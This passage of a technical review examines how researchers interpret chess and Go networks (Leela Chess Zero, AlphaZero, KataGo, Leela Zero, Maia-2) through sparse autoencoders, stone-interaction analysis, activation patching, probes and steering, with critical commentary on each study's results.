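$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contrast}} = \lVert \mathbf{c}^+ - \mathbf{c}^- \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{d}^+ \odot \mathbf{d}^- \rVert_1$$

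The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A shared feature incurs no penalty if it has the same strength for both lines, and a penalty of 0.5 if its strengths are 2 and 1.5. A differentiating feature incurs no penalty if its strengths are 3 and 0, but a penalty of 6 if they are 3 and 2. To make sure that the shared features represent the starting position, the training also includes reconstructing $\mathbf{h}(s_0)$ from them alone.

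This loss doesn't require the differentiating features to have anything to do with good play. "Rook on d1" would be a perfectly acceptable feature if the rook reaches d1 in only one of the lines. Poupart therefore trains a linear probe $\mathcal{P}$ on the differentiating features, together with the dictionary, to predict whether an input came from the better line:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pm} = -\log \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{d}^+) - \log\left(1 - \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{d}^-)\right)$$

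The loss is small when the probe gives the better line a probability near 1 and the worse line a probability near 0, so training favors dictionary features that separate the two lines.

The finished dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time. It explains 81% of the variance in activations that Poupart describes as having 256 dimensions. It is fairly dense compared with BT4's sparse models, which use 30 features for activations with four times as many dimensions.

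Poupart generated the better and worse lines without a full tree search, which was possible because the rule for scoring moves ignores visit counts. The rule scores each possible move with a weighted sum of three network outputs: the value of the resulting position, the policy probability of the move, and a term based on Leela's estimate of how long the game will last. Worse lines came from random sampling among the other moves.

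Poupart also tested several versions of the rule in matches against a player that used only the network's policy. The best version came close to even, with an average score of −0.05 where 0 is an even match, but the others lost, scoring between −0.36 and −0.55. The label "better" thus reflects the network's quick judgement, and some of the "worse" lines may be just as good. The paper describes no step for removing near-equal pairs, although Schut and colleagues considered such a step necessary.

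### Sanity checks on the contrastive dictionary

Poupart ran several checks on positions the dictionary had not met in training. These are the main results:

| | Shared features | Differentiating features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active less than 0.1% of the time | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Active more than 10% of the time | 58 | 119 | 177 |
| Spread over squares (entropy) | 2.18 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Spread over lines (entropy) | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.02 |
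| Probe for line quality, precision | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
| Probe for line quality, recall | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| Probe for line quality, F1 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.578 |

Poupart counts the 153 rarely active features as dead. All of them are shared features, which suggests that the shared part of the dictionary was larger than necessary. The differentiating features have the opposite problem, with 119 active more than 10% of the time. The 177 overactive features must account for at least 18 of the 73 features active on an average input, so a substantial part of each average description comes from features that are active too often to be very specific.

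Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread. Poupart doesn't give the unit, but with natural logarithms, 2.18 is the entropy of a feature that is equally active on about nine squares. Shared features have lower values because their activity is concentrated on fewer squares and, especially, on fewer lines. Poupart concludes that the shared features have overfitted and act partly as look-up tables for particular games. One unwanted feature was active on almost every square in one line and inactive in another position. Another was active mostly on the corner square a1, regardless of the position.

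The paper is inconsistent about its most important results, those from the probe. The text says that the probe did better with the shared features, but the table shows F1 scores of 0.537 for the shared features and 0.566 for the differentiating ones. The design should produce the result in the table, because a shared feature is supposed to have the same strength for both lines and so can't help to tell them apart.

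But the differentiating features did only slightly better, and neither set did well. If the test data has equal numbers of better and worse lines, as the pairing implies, the precision and recall correspond to an accuracy of about 54% for the shared features, 57% for the differentiating ones and 58% for all of them, compared with 50% for guessing. F1 is misleading here, because a probe that always answered "better" on the same data would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any score in the table.

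In another check, Poupart grouped the test samples into clusters, once by their shared features and once by their differentiating features. The two groupings had little in common, so the two halves of the dictionary do describe different things. Poupart then measured how varied each cluster was:

| Mean entropy within clusters, as printed | Shared features | Differentiating features |
|---|---|---|
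| Square | 2.2 | 2.53 |
| Line quality | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Line | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Some of these labels must be wrong. Line quality has only two values, better and worse, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 in bits. The last two rows are probably swapped. If so, the clusters typically contain a mixture of better and worse lines, which is consistent with the probe's weak results. Poupart found no clear difference between the two groupings on any of these measures and recommends using both kinds of features together, after removing the overly specific ones.

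### Features and their taxonomy

Poupart shows two features in detail and describes them as cherry-picked. One seems to concern the safety of pieces. In one of its top positions, it marks the king, a traditional safe square for the king, and the path between them. The other seems to concern threats by rooks. In one position it marks the square from which a rook could give check, and in another it is active where a rook should capture a knight. Both descriptions are plausible, but each rests on two of the feature's 16 strongest examples, and Poupart tested neither description with a rule.

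Since nobody could inspect all 2,048 features this way, Poupart also built an automatic taxonomy. The procedure first compresses the features' activation patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation. It then puts each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until they form a tree. A researcher can cut the tree near the top for a few broad families or lower down for many narrow ones.

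Some clear clusters appeared, though many features belonged to none of them. Features in the same cluster tended to be active on the same inputs, but their directions in activation space were no more alike than those of features from different clusters. This makes the taxonomy useful for browsing, because someone who finds an interesting feature can look at its neighbours. However, it doesn't label the groups or show whether a group reflects a chess idea or only a type of position that the features share.

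The best evidence for adding the contrast comes from a workshop poster on the same project, which compares the contrastive SAE with an ordinary one on Lichess puzzles. Poupart replaced the network's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and then removed one feature at a time. Removing a contrastive feature tended to affect puzzle performance more than removing an ordinary one, which tended to have a larger effect on reconstruction accuracy. This is consistent with the contrast steering the SAE towards planning. However, the poster presents the comparison only as a density plot and lists a shallow analysis of the features' relevance among its limitations.

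### One vector or a whole dictionary

The poor result of Poupart's probe does not necessarily count against Schut and colleagues' method. Both assume that better and worse lines differ linearly, but the probe has a much harder task. Schut and colleagues fit a new vector for every position, so the vector can represent more space in one position and a safer king in another. Poupart's probe uses a single set of weights for all positions, so it can succeed only if good lines have something in common across positions.

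Their value is one thing they should have in common. The inputs include both the starting position and the later one, so a probe could in principle estimate how much the player's prospects have changed. The probe may have done so badly for several reasons. The labels are noisy, because many of the worse lines may be nearly as good. The samples appear to be individual squares, and most squares probably contain little information about the quality of a whole line. Leela also turns the board around after each move to face the player whose turn it is. If the data mixes odd and even depths, the same feature could be a good sign in one sample and a bad sign in another. Poupart mentions the related problem that features can mean different things for White and Black.

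Poupart doesn't report how well a probe separates the lines using the original activations. If that probe also reached about 58%, the dictionary would have preserved what little linear information there was. If it reached 80%, the dictionary would have lost most of the information it was designed to isolate. The weak score makes it premature to call the differentiating features "planning concepts", but without this comparison it doesn't show that Leela lacks such concepts.

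The two methods have complementary weaknesses. A dictionary is fitted to activations from many positions, so its features are less likely to reflect an accident of one game, though Poupart's look-up features show that this can still happen. However, most of its capacity goes to reconstruction, so it may miss an idea that matters in only a few positions. The convex method is fitted only to the preference being explained, so it could find a rare idea from a single example, but it could just as easily return a meaningless vector. A natural way to combine them would be to solve the convex problem using a dictionary's feature strengths in place of the raw activations. The result would be a short list of features that researchers could inspect one by one.

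### How unsupervised the methods are

Both methods learn from labels, but no person supplies them. The labels mark which line is better according to AlphaZero's search or, in Poupart's case, the network's own scores. The methods are therefore similar to a probe trained on labels from the program under study. This helps in finding unfamiliar ideas, because the labels don't depend on what people already know about chess.

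Comparing lines also limits what the methods can find. A concept that is equally present in every line will not appear in the vector, however important it is to the evaluation of the position. If White has the bishop pair throughout, for example, the inequalities contain no information about it. The methods also carry over AlphaZero's mistakes, because when it prefers a line for a bad reason, the optimisation looks for a vector that represents that reason.

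People also choose how large a difference in value counts as a preference, how deep the lines should be, which layer to examine and which positions to start from. Schut and colleagues begin with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move, hoping to find ideas that the program learned late. They also assume that each concept is a sparse direction. Together, these choices determine which kinds of chess concepts the method can find, without specifying any particular concept.

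Outsiders can examine Poupart's choices more easily, because the code and data are public. Schut and colleagues published their prototypes but not the AlphaZero games they started from. Their optimisation needs only a network's activations and a search tree with values and visit counts, which Leela and KataGo also produce. They suggest it could work for other systems but tested it only on AlphaZero in chess.

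## What has been found inside Go networks

Researchers have published much less about what happens inside Go networks than inside chess networks. A limited search, mostly for work on KataGo, found no sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on KataGo, Leela Zero or any other strong Go program, though one may exist. By comparison, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero since 2024, when *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* appeared. The Go studies the search found divide KataGo's evaluation among the stones on the board, examine single channels, or connect activations with what human players wrote about a position.

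### Dividing an evaluation among the stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, wanted to find shapes that KataGo values and people don't know about. They take White's winning probability $p$ from KataGo's value network and convert it into a score,

$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0 in an even game and positive when White is ahead. Then they remove stones from the board in every possible combination and record the score each time. For a set of stones $S$, the AND interaction is

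$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the stones in $T$ remain. This measures what the stones in $S$ contribute together, beyond what the smaller sets among them contribute.

Suppose there are three white stones and KataGo gives these scores:

| Stones left on the board | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one stone | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 |
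| 2 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.1 |

Each stone has an effect of 0.2 on its own. Stones 1 and 2 have an interaction of 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the other two pairs have none. The interaction among all three is 2.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. These effects add up to the full score of 2.1. Taking away stone 3 removes every effect that involves it, and the remaining effects add up to 0.9, the score for stones 1 and 2.

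AND interactions are a clumsy way to describe stones that can substitute for each other. Suppose White is safe if any one of three stones is present, so that the score is 1 with at least one of them and 0 with none. Describing this takes seven AND interactions: +1 for each stone, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. Zhou and colleagues therefore add OR interactions, which take effect when any stone in the set is present:

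$$I_{\mathrm{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\mathrm{or}}(N\setminus T)$$

Here $N$ is the full set of stones and $v_{\mathrm{or}}$ is the part of the score assigned to OR interactions. A single OR interaction of strength 1 accounts for the example. An optimisation divides the score between the two kinds of interaction by minimising the sum of their absolute effects, the same L1 penalty as in an SAE.

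### Few interactions, but large ones

Zhou and colleagues analyse five white and five black stones at a time and treat the rest of the board as fixed, because ten stones form 1,024 possible sets and each extra stone doubles that number. They took their positions from games that KataGo played against itself.

In the first version of the method, 80–85% of the interactions had negligible effects. In the final version, tested on 50 positions, more than 90% had small effects. About 100–250 interactions were usually enough to explain a position, and sums of interactions closely followed KataGo's scores on all 1,024 versions of the board.

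The full set of interactions reproduces the scores by construction, so a close match is informative only if few interactions are needed. Describing 1,024 scores with 100–250 numbers is a moderate reduction. The optimisation can also shift each score by up to 0.38 to absorb noise, enough to change a 50% chance of winning to 59%. Some allowance is necessary because the alternating sum magnifies small errors. If the errors are independent, the interaction among ten stones has a typical error 32 times that of a single score.

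A bigger problem was that most interactions involved many stones, and a large pattern is likely to occur in only one position. In one illustration, three-stone patterns from one board also appeared on another, but an eight-stone pattern did not. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to KataGo's training. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, whereas removing stones can leave five white ones and one black one. On such lopsided boards, the score levels off instead of rising steadily with each extra stone, and the formula can only account for this with large sets of stones.

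The solution is to subtract a correction that depends on the difference in stone numbers. The correction starts as the average score for that difference, and the optimisation then adjusts it. An optional penalty applies to interactions of six to ten stones, which make up 386 of the 1,024 sets. The revised method produced much weaker interactions among large sets of stones.

The resulting shapes are easier to read, but some of their simplicity comes from the correction and the penalty rather than KataGo. The correction also makes KataGo evaluate boards that almost never occur in a game. Removing a stone can cut a group in two or give an enemy group another liberty, an adjacent empty point that keeps it from being captured. A change in the score may therefore reflect several changes in the position.

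### Shapes shown to professional players

Since a list of 100–250 interactions is too long to teach, Zhou and colleagues look for coalitions, smaller sets of stones that recur in several interactions. A coalition $T$ receives a share of every interaction that contains it:

$$\varphi(T) = \sum_{S\supseteq T} \frac{|T|}{|S|}\left[I_{\mathrm{and}}(S) + I_{\mathrm{or}}(S)\right]$$

In the example with three white stones, the coalition of stones 1 and 2 receives all of the interaction between those two stones (0.5) and two thirds of the interaction among all three (1.0), for a total of about 1.17.

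The researchers marked 50 coalitions with guidance from professional Go players and compared KataGo's values for them with the players' opinions. Many of the values matched their opinions. In one position, adding a white stone to a shape lowered its value, and the players also considered the stone a wasted move. Other values puzzled the players. One four-stone coalition scored 1.34 in White's favour, but replacing one of its stones with another from the same position gave 1.71 in Black's favour.

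The puzzling cases could be new knowledge or artifacts of the method. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the values change with a different choice of ten stones or a different penalty. The players were also co-authors and helped to choose the coalitions, so human judgement narrowed the search. The study also doesn't test whether anyone plays better after seeing the shapes. Newer work on Go includes *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) and a study of human players, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026).

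A dictionary feature from an SAE, such as those of Karvonen and colleagues, can fire in thousands of games, so a researcher can look for what those games have in common. An interaction refers to particular stones on a particular board, and researchers must repeat the whole calculation for the next position. Zhou and colleagues also never look at KataGo's activations, so their method can't show which layer detects a shape, and it gives researchers nothing inside the network to amplify or remove. However, it does give each interaction's effect on the evaluation, which researchers have to measure separately for a dictionary feature.

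### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) looked for the part of Leela Zero that evaluates ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group with every move, and the defender can only extend the group, which zigzags diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. If it first runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the defender escapes. The right move can therefore depend on a single stone far away.

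Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladder information as input, whereas Leela Zero has to compute it. Leela Zero's network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. Du created 50 pairs of boards, with a ladder breaker on one board in each pair. On average, Leela Zero's policy gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (both figures come from averaged log probabilities).

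To find out which channels matter, Du used activation patching. This means running the network on the board without a breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the matching board that has one. The effect of a patch is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0% means that nothing changed, and 100% means that the network chose as if the breaker were there.

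Patching channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, equivalent to lowering the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Patching channel 244, the next most important, had an effect of 15.7%. Patching one channel changes only 1,805 numbers, so the large effect of patching channel 118 is strong evidence that Leela Zero uses it to judge these ladders.

The channel responds to the breaker early. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so in one of Du's examples it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder. The activations of channel 118 differed drastically between the two boards by layer 4 (counting from 0). Du concluded that Leela Zero probably uses simple heuristics and does not play the ladder out internally. Some channels looked as if they were playing it out when Du plotted their activations, but they turned out to have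 no causal role in the choice of move.

Channel 118 seems to indicate a potential ladder breaker whether or not there is a ladder to break, so it would be wrong to call it a ladder detector. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly changed. The channel also covers only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found what appears to be a similar early channel for each of the other three directions.

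Du couldn't fully explain how the network computes channel 118. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that help form it, but together these reproduced only about 40% of its effect. The boards were artificial, and their ladders had only two starting lengths because Leela Zero judged shorter and longer ladders much less well.

Some of Du's other findings affect how researchers should read heat maps of a Go board. Most channels store information about a point at that point, but some store it one row lower, which leaves the top edge free for information about passing. Du used this to predict that Leela Zero would treat four rotated copies of the same position differently, and one copy did get two to three times the pass probability of the others. The network also stores its estimate of who is winning in checkerboard patterns. A dictionary applied to one point at a time would probably learn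 some features that reflect these storage methods, and they could look like patterns of stones.

### Circular groups and territory

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's predicted chance of winning is typically over 99% until just before the capture. To find out why, they compared KataGo's activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions with the ring broken. They broke the ring by recolouring one or two stones or moving one, without changing the best move or the safety of any group.

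In layer 26 of a 40-block KataGo network, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between that network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. As a control, Wang and colleagues moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual. They didn't patch the channels, so it isn't clear whether the channels cause the misjudgement. The differences between the two networks became large at around layer 21, so the cause may lie before layer 26.

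David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the ring and the network counts the same liberties several times. If he is right, a feature for "safe group" learned from KataGo would be active on some groups that are about to be captured. This makes it harder to find new knowledge, because a concept unfamiliar to people may be a mistake that people don't make. Further training has not removed this mistake. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports an attack of this type that won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 search passes per move.

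A comment on Du's post, apparently by Wu, describes a more familiar concept, territory, in a small network trained only to predict human moves. According to the comment, one of the network's channels closely resembles predicted territory. This is better evidence than finding territory in KataGo would be, because Wu trained KataGo to predict it. However, the evidence rests on how the channel looks in a plot.

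### Players' comments as labels

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from 458,182 human comments on 9,524 games in the Go Teaching Ladder, an archive in which volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They recorded whether each comment contained any of 30 Go terms, then trained linear probes to predict this from a network's activations on the position. They probed every layer of two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and the other ELF OpenGo, which learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

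The approach is partly supervised. Nobody has to write a rule for "influence" or label positions by hand, but the probe can only find ideas that players already have words for. These are some of the best AUROC scores across layers, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
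| Joseki (a standard local sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeated capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues attribute such results to correlations with Go concepts. Correlation may also partly explain the high scores for "pincer" and "joseki". Players use both words mostly in the opening, so a probe could predict them fairly well just by detecting a nearly empty board.

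The networks may have the concepts despite the low scores, because reviewers often mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things that are obvious to both players. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used hand-written rules to label positions for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, the average AUROC rose to 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. Ladders had the lowest score of the four.

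Probes found the rule-based patterns most easily in early layers and the words from comments in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract ideas, but they don't claim that either network uses what the probes detect.

### Why Go may be harder than chess

The best-supported reason is that many Go concepts are hard to write as rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that hand-written evaluation functions worked in chess but failed in Go, because influence, territory and the survival of groups depend on the whole context. Tomlin and colleagues call it "essentially impossible" to write rules for many of the game's concepts.

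Judging from these two sources, Go probably has nothing comparable to Stockfish's evaluation terms for checking features. The rule-based checks on Leela's chess features would work in Go for simple things such as liberties, but not for "good shape". KataGo's predictions could fill some of the gap. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), for example, combines comments from the Go Teaching Ladder with KataGo's estimates of the winner, the score and the owner of each point. Those estimates could help to label features in Leela Zero, but they would be less useful for checking KataGo itself, because the features and the labels could contain the same mistake.

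Even a simple count, such as a group's liberties, can depend on the state of the whole group. Another comment on Du's post argues that a network probably tracks something closer to "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two literal liberties may take three moves to capture, because the opponent must first play a preparatory move. A feature that correctly represented fighting liberties would fail a test based on the literal count.

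The size of the board and the single type of piece are less certain obstacles, because nobody seems to have tested whether they make features harder to interpret. A Go board has 361 points, so a dictionary has to process over five times as many activations per position as in chess. Chess pieces also provide hundreds of simple labels, such as "knight on f3", whereas a point in Go is only black, white or empty. If a feature highlights a group of 30 stones, it could represent the group's shape, its liberties or its chance of survival. Du gives the large board and single type of piece as reasons to study Go, since they should push a network towards general algorithms instead of memorised positions.

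Symmetry may add to the difficulty, though this too is an inference. Leela Zero seems to have separate channels for ladders in different directions, and a Go board can be rotated and reflected in eight ways. Feature splitting could therefore divide one concept among as many as eight features. Researchers could check by rotating a position and seeing whether a different feature activates.

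## Changing one concept and watching the move

A probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the network never uses that concept to choose a move. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the network chooses a different move.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both have the value 1 when the enemy king is exposed and 0 when it is safe. The later layers score a sacrifice as twice the second neuron's value and don't use the first. A probe that reads only the first neuron would classify the king's safety correctly every time. But adding 1 to that neuron leaves the sacrifice's score unchanged, while adding 1 to the second neuron raises it by 2.

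Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activation, and ablation removes whatever amount of it is there. For a direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ of length 1,

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{z} + a\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\text{ablated}} = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{z}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Steering shows whether strengthening a concept can change the move, and ablation shows whether the usual move depends on it. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the concept is unused, because the network may have the same information somewhere else. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern in an Othello model, for instance, the model could usually still recognise the move. Steering is more likely to make an unused concept look used, because a large enough push along almost any direction will change some moves. A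 changed move therefore means little without a comparison.

### Amplifying strategic themes in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues used steering to check the vectors that their method derives from the search tree. They worked with 14 labelled themes from the Strategic Test Suite, each with 100 positions and a set of correct moves for each position. They found a vector $\mathbf{v}$ for the theme and replaced the activation $\mathbf{z}$ with

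$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z} + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

The fraction rescales the concept vector to the length of the activation, and $\beta$ then sets its size relative to the activation. The other constant, $\alpha$, ranges from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the scaled concept vector.

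They settled on $\beta = 0.01$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula keeps half of $\mathbf{z}$ and adds a vector 1% as long as that half. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the added vector is 9% as long as what remains of $\mathbf{z}$.

A 1% push can change individual neurons substantially because the concept vectors are sparse, so the push falls on few neurons. Layer 19 has 16,384 neurons, and a typical neuron's value is about 1/128 of the length of the whole activation. If a concept vector had ten equal entries, the push at $\alpha = 0.5$ would change each of those ten neurons by about 40% of the typical size that remains.

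The researchers then counted the puzzles in which the policy's top move was one of the correct moves, and reported the relative change. If AlphaZero went from 60 correct answers to 63, that would be a 5% improvement. They did this at layers 18 and 19, the last two before the network splits into policy and value, and at layer 23, in the policy head.

Amplifying a theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's results on that theme, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that had done best in the earlier validation on test cases. This is the most persuasive part of the result, because the effect of a disturbance unrelated to the concept should not depend on how well the vector captures the concept. Measuring improvement in relative terms complicates the comparison a little, because themes that AlphaZero found difficult could look more responsive. A rise from 20 correct answers to 22 counts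 as 10%, while a rise from 80 to 82 counts as 2.5%.

The appendix explains how they chose $\beta$. They took two themes at random from the same test suite and tried values up to 2. These are some of the scores at layer 23, which are apparently percentages of puzzles solved:

| β | Size of the added part at α = 0.5, relative to what remains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 59.42 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 58.58 |
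| 0.5 | 50% | 53.92 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 47.75 |
| 2.0 | 200% | 40.33 |

Schut and colleagues describe the results as not very sensitive to $\beta$, which is true up to about 0.1. Two themes together have 200 puzzles, so the difference between the top two rows is less than two puzzles. Above 0.1, increasing $\beta$ clearly makes the results worse, perhaps because the later layers receive activations unlike any they normally process.

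Neither the account of the experiment nor the appendix on $\beta$ mentions a random direction. This matters because the formula both adds the concept and shrinks the original activation, and shrinking alone can change a move. Suppose the policy scores move A as $2z$ and move B as $z + 0.8$. When $z = 1$, A wins by 2.0 to 1.8. When $z$ is halved, B wins by 1.3 to 1.0, even with no concept added. Running the same experiment with $\beta = 0$ would show how much of the improvement comes from the shrinking.

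The score also seems to cover all 100 positions of a theme, including those that Schut and colleagues used to find the vector. If so, some of the improvement could come from details specific to those positions.

The experiment used only themes that chess players had already named and collected puzzles for. It is therefore evidence that the optimisation can find directions that influence AlphaZero's moves, but not direct evidence that the newly discovered concepts do so.

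### Amplifying dictionary features in Maia-2

Maia-2 is a clear example of a network with readable information that doesn't determine its move. It takes the player's rating as an input, grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Playing Dumb* uses 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but switches to a chess engine's best move at some higher rating. A blunder here is a move that lowers the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points.

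Linear probes detected 172 concepts in Maia-2's activations with an average accuracy of about 96%. Most of these concepts are threats to a piece on a particular square. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across ratings. So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player and leaves a piece to be captured, its activations usually still contain the information that the piece is under attack.

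To see whether they could make Maia-2 act on this information, the researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP output of each of its two transformer blocks. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well they separated positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the strengths of the best features in the second block by a constant, decoded the result and put it back into the network. They tried the top 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 features and factors of 2, 5, 10 or 20, and used training positions to choose the best combination for each concept at almost every rating.

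Multiplying feature strengths is a more conservative intervention than adding a vector because it can amplify only features already active in the position. A factor of 10 raises a strength of 0.3 to 3.0 but leaves a strength of 0 unchanged.

The table gives the results on held-out positions, averaged over the 71 concepts with enough data. In the last column, the researchers left the activations alone and retrained only the final layer, which turns them into moves:

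| | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move, 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| Best move, 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

The last two rows cover every rating below the point where the unchanged network switches to the best move, not just the lowest band. A move ignores the concept if it fails to deal with it, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

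The comparison with random features is essential because of how the researchers chose the positions. At the lowest rating, Maia-2 is wrong in every position by definition, so no disturbance can make it do worse there. The 14.4% comes entirely from the other rating in that band, 1100–1199. Random features raised that figure by 1.9 percentage points, and concept features raised it by 28.3. The contrast is smaller for blunders, where random features account for about a quarter of the reduction.

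However, the random features may not have disturbed the network as much as the concept features did. The features that detect a threat are likely to be active in positions with that threat, whereas 20 features chosen at random may nearly all be inactive, and multiplying an inactive feature does nothing. A fairer comparison would use random features that are active in the same position and change the activation by the same amount.

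The researchers tested whether the retrained final layers were specific to a concept, and the result was convincing. A layer trained on one concept did much better on that concept, but on other concepts it did worse on average than the unchanged network at nearly all ratings. They didn't run a similar test for SAE steering, so steering the features for "threat to the knight on e5" could be making Maia-2 more careful in general.

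The SAE learned its features without labels, but the researchers used labels in two later steps. They used 93 labelled chess concepts to choose which version of the dictionary to keep, then used the labels for the target concepts to choose which features to amplify. The result is good evidence that an unsupervised dictionary can contain features that influence moves, but it doesn't show how to find those features without knowing which concepts to look for.

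### Solutions that Leela's last layers drop

The third experiment concerns a Leela network that sometimes ranks the right move first halfway through its computation but the wrong one first at the end. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied this network, which has 15 layers and 768 numbers per square. For each layer, they switched off what the later layers add and passed the result to the policy head to get the top-ranked move, a method called the logit lens.

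They call a puzzle "forgotten" if some earlier layer solves it but the full network doesn't. They collected 8,648 of these, choosing only puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead and whose later moves the network plays correctly once given the first. In 87.3% of them, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Overall, the last layer still makes the network much stronger. The full network plays at 2268 Elo in their tournament, while the policy from the second-to-last layer plays at only 1670.

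With so many layers, some could produce the right move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the network had looked ahead. One attention head in layer 12 (of layers 0 to 14) carries information from the square where the player's next move lands back to the square where the current move lands. They cut this link in 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the second-last layer still ranked the solution first. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links did this in only 9.8%.

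A head in layer 13 carries some of the same information and can act as a backup, so cutting only the first link understates how much the solution depends on look-ahead. Cutting the corresponding link in layer 13 as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety too strongly. To measure this, they used terms from Stockfish's evaluation function, such as the safety of the player's king. If $c(s)$ is the value of a term in position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is

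$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a preference of −12 + 7 = −5. If the probabilities shift to 0.1 and 0.9, the preference becomes −4 + 9 = +5. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers did shift towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

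To steer the network, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for a term. They averaged this direction over the same kind of positions and added a multiple of it to all 64 squares. The strongest effect came from steering at layer 13, just before the last layer, to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The best setting added a vector half as long as an average activation, much more than the 1% in the AlphaZero example.

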